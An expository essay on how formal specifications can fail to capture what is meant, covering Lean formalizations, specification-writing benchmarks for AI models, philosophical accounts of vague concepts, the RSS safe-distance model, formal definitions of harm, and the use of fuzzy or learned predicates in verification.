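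Buzzard recommends four questions for anyone who reads that a proof "is checked in Lean". The first is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, and the second is whether the code compiles, which can be difficult to check. When he tried to compile the Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores.

Four days after the OpenAI release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. A month later, Buzzard reported on Xena that 290 of the results came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.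 Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete. People haven't done all the checks yet, but he has no reason to think that the remaining ones will fail.

The work needed for such a check depends on the definitions the statement uses. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which human experts have checked, so there is little room for a mistake or a trick.

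The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification sorts them into some infinite families and 26 "sporadic" groups that fit into no family. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long. The company Axiom announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its AI agents had proved the classification in Lean in 24 days, with about 43.1 million lines of code.

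The theorem takes only a few lines of Lean to state, but it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly in a library that an AI wrote. In November, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. For example, if a typing error had turned one sporadic group into some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved.

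But the proof is evidence against only one kind of mistake. If the definition of one of the families admitted groups that don't belong there, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove. A definition that admitted every finite simple group would make the classification trivial.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

A software specification can also fail to say what was meant. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order for every input. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof takes one line, and any checker will accept it.

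The specification has no condition that the output must contain the same elements as the input. That condition is easy to get wrong too, as the input 2, 1, 2 shows:

| Condition on the output | Wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| It is in ascending order | the empty list |
| It is in ascending order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in ascending order, as long as the input, and contains the same values | 1, 1, 2 |
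| It is in ascending order and contains each value as often as the input does | none |

The last version is exact for numbers because only one list satisfies it, but it may not be enough for other data. If a clinic sorts its patients by age, someone has to decide whether patients of the same age must keep their original order.

A specification usually also describes which inputs the program must handle, and it is just as easy to make errors in that part. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 if the number is absent. One faulty specification allows only lists without repeated numbers, so it excludes inputs the program should handle. Another allows unsorted lists. A third never permits the answer −1, and a fourth accepts any position of the number instead of the first.

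### How often people and AI systems get it right

*Clever* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written specification in Lean. An AI writes its own specification from the description, and the benchmark accepts it only with a proof that it is equivalent to the human-written one.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on all 161 problems. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, wrote specifications that counted as valid for 159 problems (98.8 per cent). Only 67 of its specifications passed the benchmark's own test.

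The difference comes from how Sosso and colleagues judged validity. After Claude wrote a specification, a fresh copy of Claude tried to prove it equivalent to the person's version. If this failed, the copy had to argue which version was wrong, or that both were reasonable readings of the English. A specification counted as valid if the proof succeeded, if only the person's version was wrong, or if both readings were defensible. So Claude was mostly judging its own work, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its arguments and found them sound. The figure of 159 also combines successes from three runs, one of which allowed up to four attempts at a problem. The best single run produced 157.

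The result is probably a little too favourable. When Claude later tried to prove programs correct against its own specifications, it sometimes found defects that the earlier comparison had missed. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a model can be too lenient when it assesses its own work. When they asked GPT-5.3-Codex to assess 191 of its own specifications that had failed a concrete test, it approved 49 of them.

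The evidence about human-written specifications is firmer. Claude found errors in 80 of the 161, and the benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. Many errors were slips in the formal language. In 15 problems, the author had written "and" where "if … then" was needed. "The list is not empty and the result is its largest number" looks similar to "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number", but no program can satisfy the first version when given an empty list.

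Sosso and colleagues also had Claude write programs for the flawed specifications and prove the programs correct. Claude succeeded on 34 of the 81 flawed problems (including one further problem with a faulty helper function), producing valid proofs of the wrong property. It succeeded in 13 of the 17 cases where the error had weakened the specification, and in 21 of the 64 cases with other errors. As with the classification, a proof attempt more often exposes a demand that is too strong or impossible than one that is too weak.

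### Five ways to check a specification

One method is to prove consequences that the right statement should have. For example, a good sorting specification should let us prove that the only correct output for 3, 1, 2 is 1, 2, 3. This proof fails for the version that allows an empty list. A particularly easy check is to show that at least one case satisfies the assumptions, which would have immediately exposed the problem with the statement about 3ˣ = 5.

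*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves how many elements each group has and that it is simple. A wrong definition would probably fail one of these checks. But two of the families contain different groups with the same number of elements, so counting elements can't show whether someone has confused them. Höhn distinguishes them by the number of conjugacy classes of involutions (elements of order two). This method catches an error only if it affects a property that someone thought to check.

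Testing a specification is similar to testing a program, except that the tests need wrong answers as well as right ones. The weak sorting specification, which requires only that the output be in order, accepts every correctly sorted list and rejects every list in the wrong order. Tests reveal its fault only if they include an ordered list with missing or altered elements.

Agarwal and colleagues took their tests for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors write inputs designed to break one another's programs. Each problem had more than 200 tests on average. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed for 77 per cent when the tests included only valid inputs and correct outputs, but for 58 per cent when they also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs.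 The model could solve 153 of 187 problems in Python after writing faulty specifications for them, so the faults often did not come from misunderstanding the problem.

Tests can also miss a whole part of the specification. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, constructed a specification that accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one in the test suite, but its condition on inputs excluded every input the program was supposed to handle. Any program satisfies such a specification, so they recommend scoring the condition on inputs separately.

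People who don't know Lean can check a formal statement by having it translated back into plain language. A person or a model translates the statement without seeing the original text, and someone compares the translation with what they wanted. This should reveal that a Lean file contains Corollary 5.4 instead of Lech's conjecture. It would probably not reveal the error in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem, because "for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*" is both an accurate translation and the usual wording of the theorem. A reader might also accept "the output is in ascending order" as a fair description of sorting. And a translator who recognizes a famous theorem may write that theorem instead of what the code contains.

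People can also try to prove that two independently written specifications are equivalent. If one author forgot to require the same elements and the other didn't, the proof fails, and the attempt reveals that the specifications differ on the empty list. For the classification, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a Lean statement of the theorem, without its proof, years before Axiom's agents wrote theirs, so the two could be compared. A proof that the two statements list the same groups would be strong evidence for both, unless both contain the same mistake, copied from the literature.

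Agreement between specifications can also mislead. Sosso and colleagues found two cases in which Claude had proved its specification equivalent to the person's version only because no program could satisfy either. Disagreement isn't always a sign of error, since 13 problems had a sound reference specification that Claude never matched because it had read the English differently. A failed search for an equivalence proof may mean only that the proof is hard to find. Measuring how similar the two texts look can miss differences in meaning. One of the similarity scores that Nair and colleagues used ignores numbers and the signs ≤, ≥ and ≠, so it would barely distinguish "at least 3" from "at most 2".

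Finally, people can read the statement and every definition it uses. A reader may notice a mistake that nobody thought to test for. They can also ask what the simplest program satisfying the specification would do, and quickly find one that returns the empty list. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers formalized by an AI, shows each Lean statement beside the original and lets readers trace its definitions. It still carries a warning that people need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

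But readers get tired and miss things, as the 80 faulty specifications in the benchmark show. They may also have a daunting amount to read. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. This is a good reason to build statements from a shared library. Each time somebody proves a theorem about a Mathlib definition, they have another chance to find out that it is wrong, and a new definition has not been checked in this way.

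### Why specifications are becoming the main cost

Another proof cannot settle whether the sorting specification matches what people mean by sorting. It would need a formal statement of what people mean, and that statement would be another specification, which might itself be wrong. A proof can, however, show that a short, readable specification is equivalent to a long, obscure one, so that people only have to check the short one.

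*So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) adds that for most software, what makes a specification right depends on how the program interacts with the outside world. That question is then not purely technical, and a better programming language can't answer it.

Formal proofs used to take so much work that the effort of checking the statement hardly mattered. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic can now do in 30 hours the work that took 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem in the summer. Reading definitions hasn't sped up in the same way. At one minute per line, a person would need 93 hours, more than two working weeks, to read the 5,600 lines behind the classification, and few people know enough about sporadic groups to do it. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has already moved from proofs to specifications and models, much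 as Kleppmann expected.

AI can take over part of this work too. In an early experiment by Sosso and colleagues, agents asked only to prove programs correct found 23 faulty entries in two benchmarks, and Claude sometimes proposed a repair and proved it without being told to. Plain mistakes such as the empty list may therefore become rare over the next few years. But AI can't settle the choices that the original description left open. One problem in the benchmark asks for a program that recognizes valid dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy, without specifying whether 3-5-2026 counts. An AI can write a reasonable specification for either answer, but only the person who wants the program can choose between them.

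## Concepts without exact boundaries and the precise definitions that replace them

Someone who asks for a program that recognizes dates can quickly decide whether 3-5-2026 counts. Nobody can settle the boundaries of "harm" or "driving carefully" that way, because new cases keep turning up that earlier uses of the words don't decide. People manage without a definition by judging each case as it comes, but a proof needs one from the start because its specification has to give a yes or a no for every situation in the model.

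### Games, birds and bookends

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but someone playing patience has no opponent, and a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it wins nothing. Tennis and chess take different kinds of skill. He tells readers who insist that there must be a common feature, "don't think, but look!" They will see a network of similarities that overlap like the build, eye colour and gait of relatives, so he calls them family resemblances. He compares the concept to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres, none of which runs its whole length.

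The members of a cluster concept, such as "game", resemble one another, but no set of features belongs to all of them and to nothing else. One could join all the features of all known games with "or" and call the result a definition, but Wittgenstein regards this as playing with words. The definition would also need a new entry whenever someone invented a new kind of game.

Psychologists later found evidence for this account in how people sort things. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked people to list the attributes of things in various categories, and compared the lists with ratings of how typical each thing was. The most typical members tended to be those that shared the most attributes with other members. For example, robins sing, fly and nest in trees, as many birds do, while penguins do none of these things. How often people see something matters less. As the textbook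 chapter *Nature of Categories* notes, someone may see a rug and a table every day and still find the table a much more typical piece of furniture.

A penguin is an atypical bird but certainly a bird, so differences in typicality don't show that a category has a blurred boundary. *Natural categories* (1978) provides better evidence about boundaries. In two separate sessions, 30 students judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit". They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends, and they often contradicted their own earlier answers about such borderline items. A formal definition of furniture could match what people think about chairs and cucumbers, but people have no stable opinion about bookends for it to match.

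### Cases that nobody has thought of

*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) discusses the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's 1945 observation that some words that seem exact have gaps nobody has noticed. A vague word such as "tall" has known borderline cases, which people can remove by agreeing on a limit, such as 1.835 metres for a man. But suppose that chemists define gold by the light it emits, and then find a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but also gives off a new sort of radiation. Neither the definition nor past usage determines whether the substance is gold. Waismann called this possibility open texture, and he thought that no definition of an everyday or scientific concept could rule it out completely.

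The word "mother" used to have a gap in its meaning. The woman who produced the egg was always the woman who gave birth, so nobody had to decide whether producing the egg or giving birth made her the mother. Once doctors could implant one woman's embryo in another, it was unclear which woman the word referred to. People solved the problem by coining terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

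Many philosophers would object that gold is a bad example. They hold that "gold" refers to a natural kind whose boundary science can discover, and chemists now define gold by its atomic number. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a related criticism, that Waismann does not clearly separate questions about meaning from questions about what we know. The objection has some force for chemical elements, but much less for the concepts that people want in safety specifications, such as whether a driver was careful, which no discovery in physics or biology will determine.

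Open texture causes particular trouble for formal definitions because they classify every case. Defining a mother as the woman who gives birth, for example, would have settled every case of surrogacy before anyone had considered one. A theorem that uses the definition also covers those cases, even if people would reject how the definition classifies them.

### A listener and a search program

Yudkowsky's essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008) describes concepts geometrically. Each object is a point in a space with one dimension for every property, such as mass, volume or colour. Robins lie close together because they are alike in many ways. Sparrows and pigeons are nearby, penguins and ostriches are further out, and Abraham Lincoln is very far away. "Bird" is a name for the cluster around the robins, and any simple rule for its boundary will probably have exceptions.

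Yudkowsky thinks this seldom matters in conversation. "Feathered flying things" is a good enough definition of birds, although penguins don't fly, because its purpose is to lead a listener to the right cluster. The listener notices what the things in that cluster have in common, and then relies on that instead of the definition.

A program that has only the definition can't do this. Suppose a nature reserve asks an AI to put as many feathered flying things on its land as possible for a fixed sum. A human warden would buy nest boxes. A program searching every possible purchase might find that small drones with feathers glued to them are cheaper per item. The definition makes hardly any mistakes about things that exist today, but the program looks for whatever satisfies the definition at the lowest cost instead of choosing at random from those things, and imitations are often cheaper than the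 real thing.

For the same reason, a low error rate offers little protection. If a definition is wrong about one possible design in a million, and a program searches a billion designs, the definition will be wrong about roughly a thousand of them. If those designs also score best, the program will choose one of them. A better search makes this more likely.

New technology worsens the problem by creating things that lie between the clusters. People have tested their everyday definitions only on things that have existed so far, and most possible objects have never existed. For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity stopped within minutes of one another, so any of the three could serve as a test of death. A ventilator can keep the heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working, so doctors and legislators had to decide whether to call such a patient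 dead. An AI that could invent new machines and organisms might produce thousands of such cases while pursuing some ordinary goal.

Breeding new kinds of animals might also change which groups seem natural. If engineers bred every intermediate form between swifts and bats, "small flying animal that eats insects" might become a more useful category than "bird". A definition of "bird" that used to pick out a distinct group would then split one, including some of these insect-eaters and excluding others that are nearly identical.

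### Exact stand-ins

We can replace a concept that has no exact boundaries with an exact one instead of looking for its true definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. A good replacement is similar enough to the old concept to be used in most of the same cases, and it helps people state general laws. Temperature replaced "warm" in this way, and we accept it even though the two don't always match. For example, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature.

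An explication can therefore be judged only by how well it suits some purpose, not by whether it is true. Wittgenstein also accepted that people can draw a boundary around a concept for a special purpose, but he added that the new concept is only akin to the old one, as a sharp picture may be akin to a blurred one. If the blurred picture shows a roughly rectangular red patch, several sharp rectangles would represent it fairly well. If its colours merge without any outline, a circle or a heart would do just as well as a rectangle. Wittgenstein thought that anyone who looks for definitions in ethics is in this second situation.

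Language models can now draft explications. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes a system that starts from goals such as "respond correctly to a sudden obstacle on the road". A language model breaks the goal into conditions, such as the driver applying emergency braking, and translates them into logical rules. Other software then checks that the rules are well formed, don't contradict one another and preserve certain safety properties. Rules could pass all these checks and still be a poor account of a correct response, for instance if they required emergency braking with a lorry close behind.

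### A safe following distance

The legal standard for careful driving has no exact boundary. Drivers owe others a duty of care, which means taking "reasonable care" when their actions could hurt someone. Courts decide what this requires case by case, and the standard changes with social norms. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes an exact interpretation called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The three researchers work for Mobileye, which develops driving systems, and they wanted a definition because test drives can't provide enough evidence of safety. Showing that a car causes less than one death per billion hours would require about 30 billion miles of test driving, and the testing would have to start again after every software change.

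"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" defines when a car is to blame for an accident. It doesn't require that a car never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has others on all sides and cannot stop all of them from hitting it. The definition formalizes five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, remember that right of way is "given, not taken", be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

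To avoid hitting anyone from behind, a driver has to keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define this by a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the definition assumes it can. The car behind takes some time to react, and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes at least as hard as the definition requires of it. The distance is safe if the cars don't collide. This gives the formula

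*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

where *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car, *t* is the reaction time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the least braking that the definition requires of the rear car, and *c* is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

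Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the reaction time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *c* are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared:

- While its driver or computer is reacting, the rear car covers 15 metres, plus 0.4 metres because it is accelerating. It is now moving at 31.5 metres per second.
- It then needs 31.5²/8 = 124.0 metres to stop.
- The front car stops after 30²/16 = 56.3 metres.
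- The safe distance is 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres.

If the front car might brake at 10 metres per second squared, it could stop after 45 metres, and the safe distance would increase to about 94 metres.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough because the front car brakes harder. The gap may grow at first if the front car is faster, but once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on. The gap then shrinks until both cars have stopped, so if they are apart at the end, they never touched.

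The proof that a car following this rule never hits anyone from behind resembles the proof about the counter. A situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance. For the next half second, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than 3 metres per second squared. It must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is too small. The gap is exactly the safe distance when the danger begins, so this response prevents a collision by the definition of that distance. The next dangerous situation also begins from a safe gap, so the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a proof for cars travelling along a lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions.

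Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules partly to make such a proof possible. The rules don't require a driver to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, though doing so might seem considerate. If they did, a driver might have to speed up for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time. Without that requirement, a car can work out a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest one.

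### What the distance leaves out of careful driving

The formula is consistent with the ordinary judgement that the driver behind is responsible for leaving enough room. But if two cars are driving up a hill and the one in front starts to roll backwards, most people would blame the front car. The full model therefore has a separate definition for cars moving towards each other.

The formula contains two speeds and four other numbers, and it leaves out much of the rest of careful driving. A good driver also leaves more room behind someone who is weaving and slows down on seeing brake lights three cars ahead, but the distance rule requires neither. It also doesn't forbid the front car from braking sharply for no reason, which most people would call careless.

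The definition also counts drivers as careful when they rely on an assumption that turns out to be false. Suppose the rear car keeps a distance of 83 metres and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8. If the rear car does no more than the rule requires, it will hit the stationary front car at about 34 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in such a case. They want regulators to choose the assumed values, with different ones for ice or for a robotic car that reacts faster than a person.

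Choosing the numbers means deciding what drivers may expect of one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the model in a logic of obligation and permission, observes that the model separates assertive driving from aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. Cars that follow a definition suited to one city may therefore block traffic in another.

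Still, this is about as good as explication gets for an everyday concept. Following too closely is a matter of distances and speeds, so even the informal concept has an approximate boundary. People who disagree about exactly where it lies can argue over whether *c* should be 8 or 10, and then everyone can use the same number.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Harm is harder to define. In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley called it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved concepts. Two groups of researchers nevertheless published formal definitions of harm in 2022. Both definitions start from a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

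Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build on the most common philosophical account, by which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Their definition compares the action with a default action, such as giving a placebo. In the simplest case, where only the outcome matters to the person concerned, the harm done by action *A* with outcome *y* is

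harm = Σ P(*y*′ | *A*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y*′) − *U*(*y*))

Here P(*y*′ | *A*, *y*) is the probability that the default action would have led to outcome *y*′, given what actually happened, and *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum covers all possible outcomes *y*′. The "max" leaves out cases in which the default would have been worse, so benefits to some patients can't cancel harm to others.

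Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. If each treatment works equally well on patients who would have lived anyway and on those who would have died, the results for 1,000 patients are:

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
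|---|---|---|
| Survive | 800 | 800 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 100 |

The survival rates are equal, but the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. This matches the preference of doctors, who favour the first because it never kills anyone who would have recovered.

The last two rows can't come from survival figures alone, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Suppose the second treatment killed only patients who would have died anyway. A trial would still find 800 survivors in 1,000, but the harm would be zero. Calculating harm therefore requires a causal model of how the treatment works, and any proof about harm depends on that model.

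The definition can still be useful. Richens and colleagues applied it to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, based on data from clinical trials. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the effect on symptoms by only 2 per cent. They also proved that an AI can't reliably avoid needless harm by maximizing a score that depends only on the circumstances, its action and the outcome. Under mild assumptions, maximizing any such score leads to a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment, even if the AI retrains in the new conditions.

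### Batman, a waiter and a safety fence

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to the simple counterfactual test because it fails when a second cause would have done the same harm. In an example they borrow from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball hits his body. The heart attack surely harmed him, but without it the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off.

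They solve this with a more elaborate definition of causation, which lets us hold some actual facts fixed while we imagine changing others. The cannonball didn't kill Batman. If we keep that fact and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues can also handle such cases by following an action's effects only along chosen causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues complain that this gives the modeler too much freedom.

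Beckers and colleagues define an action as harming someone if the outcome is worse for that person than a default level of well-being, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The default level separates harm from a failure to help. A customer who leaves no tip makes the waiter worse off than if they had tipped. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, Beckers and colleagues would set the default at receiving one, so the customer harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, not tipping is harmless.

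They have no general recipe for choosing the default, which they regard as a strength. If two people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, the definition lets them express their disagreement as a choice between two defaults, but it doesn't determine which default is right.

An example with a self-driving car shows how much can depend on such choices. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. Its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, but much less severely than if the car had hit the vehicle. Did the car harm him?

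If doing nothing is the default action, the car did not harm Bob under the simple counterfactual test, because he would otherwise have been worse off. Beckers and colleagues conclude that it did harm him. They hold fixed the fact that he didn't hit the other vehicle, imagine that the car hadn't hit the fence, and infer that he would have been unhurt. This is artificial, since the other vehicle was in the way, but the same reasoning gives the right answer about Batman. They also define a stricter notion, under which a harmful action is *strictly* harmful only if the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse. The manufacturer can then admit that the car harmed Bob, deny that it strictly harmed him, and argue that the harm was justified.

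Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt. If the model includes this third option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. A manufacturer might want to prove that its cars never strictly harm their drivers. Bob's accident would be a counterexample to that theorem in the model with three options but not in the model with two, and no proof checker could determine which model is right.

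The two groups also disagree about more ordinary cases. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a very rare, severe allergic reaction to the medicine. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor has clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. Richens and colleagues suggest that following the guidelines could be the default action. If it is, their formula gives a harm of zero, because the doctor did what the default required. They reply that the rival definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to calculate for anything but small models.

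Both definitions are exact, so either could appear in a specification, but someone first has to supply a causal model, a list of available actions, a measure of well-being and a default. In the driving model, a regulator can settle the open questions by fixing a few numbers. For harm, the right default varies with the country and the situation, and sometimes with the moral views of the person who chooses it. Wittgenstein was right, in his warning about ethics, that many different exact definitions would fit a blurred concept like this one. But if he meant that every definition is as good as any other, he was too pessimistic, since a definition under which Batman's heart attack did not harm him would plainly be worse.

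### Accepting only the clear cases

A specification can also exclude all borderline cases instead of deciding which ones count. For example, a robot that clears the furniture out of a flat could use a definition that covers only things practically everybody would call furniture, such as chairs and tables. The robot would leave the bookends behind for someone to fetch later, but it would almost never throw away something the owner didn't regard as furniture.

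A narrow definition makes a rule cautious only if it describes what the AI *may* do. If a definition of "harm" covered only the clearest cases, a rule against harm would permit every doubtful action. A cautious rule has to define harmless actions narrowly and forbid all others.

The cost is that the AI refuses many useful actions, and in the driving model one can calculate how many. To be more cautious, a regulator can assume that the front car might brake harder, or that the rear car might brake less well. The table gives the resulting distance at 30 metres per second, together with the greatest number of cars that one lane could carry in an hour if each car is 5 metres long:

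| Braking required of the rear car (m/s²) | Hardest braking expected of the front car (m/s²) | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 21 m | 4,100 |
| 4 | 8 | 83 m | 1,200 |
| 4 | 10 | 94 m | 1,100 |
| 4 | no limit | 139 m | 750 |

The last row treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, so it needs no assumption about the front car's brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this approach because it doesn't allow a normal flow of traffic. They also reject the idea that a careful driver never makes anyone else adjust their speed, because a car that followed this rule could hardly ever change lanes on a busy street. Even the second row requires a longer gap than many human drivers leave. The familiar advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front gives only 60 metres at this speed, which the definition would classify as dangerous.

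Refusing to act also has to be safe, and it often isn't. A robot can leave the bookends where they are, but a car at full speed can't do nothing while it waits for a clear case. The driving model therefore ensures in advance that there is always room to brake. An infusion pump with a narrow rule that permits a dose only for adults with healthy kidneys would withhold a painkiller from a patient with kidney disease, who may need it badly. Such a rule is acceptable if a nurse is there to take over, but may be worse than a looser one if nobody is.

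A narrow definition can also let in things that it should exclude. The nature reserve could also require its feathered flying things to lay eggs and build nests. Each new condition would exclude some of the drones, but also some real birds, such as cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. A sufficiently inventive program might still find something that meets every condition but that nobody would call a bird. Accepting only things that closely resemble known examples would make this less likely, but people often want an AI for its new ideas. A rule that accepted only medicines very similar to existing ones, for example, would exclude most of the interesting discoveries.

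People can review the refused cases one by one, as the nurse does, but this takes time. If an AI proposes 10,000 actions a day and the definition accepts 98 per cent of them, someone has to judge the other 200 every day, and these will be the hardest.

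## Learned and graded concepts inside a specification

A specification can represent a cluster concept without drawing a sharp line through it, either by giving each case a number between 0 and 1 or by including a classifier trained on labelled examples. A machine can still check proofs about such a specification, because a formula can contain numbers and even whole neural networks.

### A degree is not a probability

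Suppose a park bans vehicles. A lorry is a vehicle and a pair of shoes isn't, but a mobility scooter is somewhere in between. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, in which every object has a degree of membership, so the scooter might be a vehicle to degree 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains how this idea led to a logic in which statements have degrees of truth, and the degrees of the parts determine the degree of the whole. A common rule gives "A and B" the smaller of the two degrees. If the scooter is a vehicle to degree 0.7 and fast to degree 0.4, it is a fast vehicle to degree 0.4.

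"70 per cent likely to be a vehicle", by contrast, expresses uncertainty about what an object is, such as a shape in the fog that is either a van or a shed. Walking closer would settle the question, and about seven in ten such shapes would turn out to be vans. Walking closer to the scooter would not settle whether it is a vehicle, because everyone can already see that it is a scooter.

Probabilities also combine differently from degrees of truth. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) point out in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* that the chance of sunshine at noon and the chance of rain at midnight don't determine the chance of both. If each is 50 per cent, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent, whereas the fuzzy rule always gives 0.5 for two statements that are each true to degree 0.5. The shape in the fog has no chance of being both a van and not a van, but the scooter is "a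 vehicle and not a vehicle" to degree 0.3, which is a fair description of a borderline case.

Confusing a probability with a degree of resemblance could be dangerous. A car should brake if there is a 1 per cent chance that the shape ahead is a child, but it needn't brake for a fire hydrant that resembles a child to degree 0.01.

Either kind of number can appear in a specification. One could prove that a robot never throws away anything that is furniture to a degree below 0.9. But someone would have to give even bookends an exact degree, and the limit of 0.9 is a sharp boundary. *RT-NeuS* (2026) describes a system that uses probabilities. It translates a question about a video into a formula about events and their order, such as a man finding branches, stripping their bark and then using them. A neural network detects the events, and a model checker, a program that analyses every path through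 a model, calculates the probability that the formula holds. The calculation is exact, but errors in the detections can make the result wrong.

### A stop-sign detector in the formula

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed putting a trained network into the specification itself. Their example is the rule that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears in front of it. Nobody can write a formula about pixels that picks out all stop signs, but people can train a network to detect them. Such a network is a learned predicate, a classifier that stands in for a concept nobody can define exactly. The proof then works as follows:

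1. The rule becomes a statement about two networks that receive the same image: if the detector's output is "yes", the controller's output is "decelerate".
2. Software translates both networks into equations and adds the opposite of the rule, namely that the detector's output is "yes" and the controller's output is something other than "decelerate".
3. As in the proofs about aircraft, a solver searches for a counterexample. If none exists, the rule holds for every possible image.

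Xie and colleagues used the network verifier Marabou as the solver, and had to change little in it because two networks are just a longer list of equations. The theorem covers only half of the possible situations:

| | Detector's output is "yes" | Detector's output is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| There is a stop sign | The car slows down | No guarantee |
| There is no stop sign | The car slows down needlessly | No guarantee |

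If snow covers a sign and the detector misses it, the car may drive on without violating the proven rule. A detector that never detected anything would make the rule vacuously true. People therefore have to test how often the detector misses a sign, and the result applies only to roads like those in the test.

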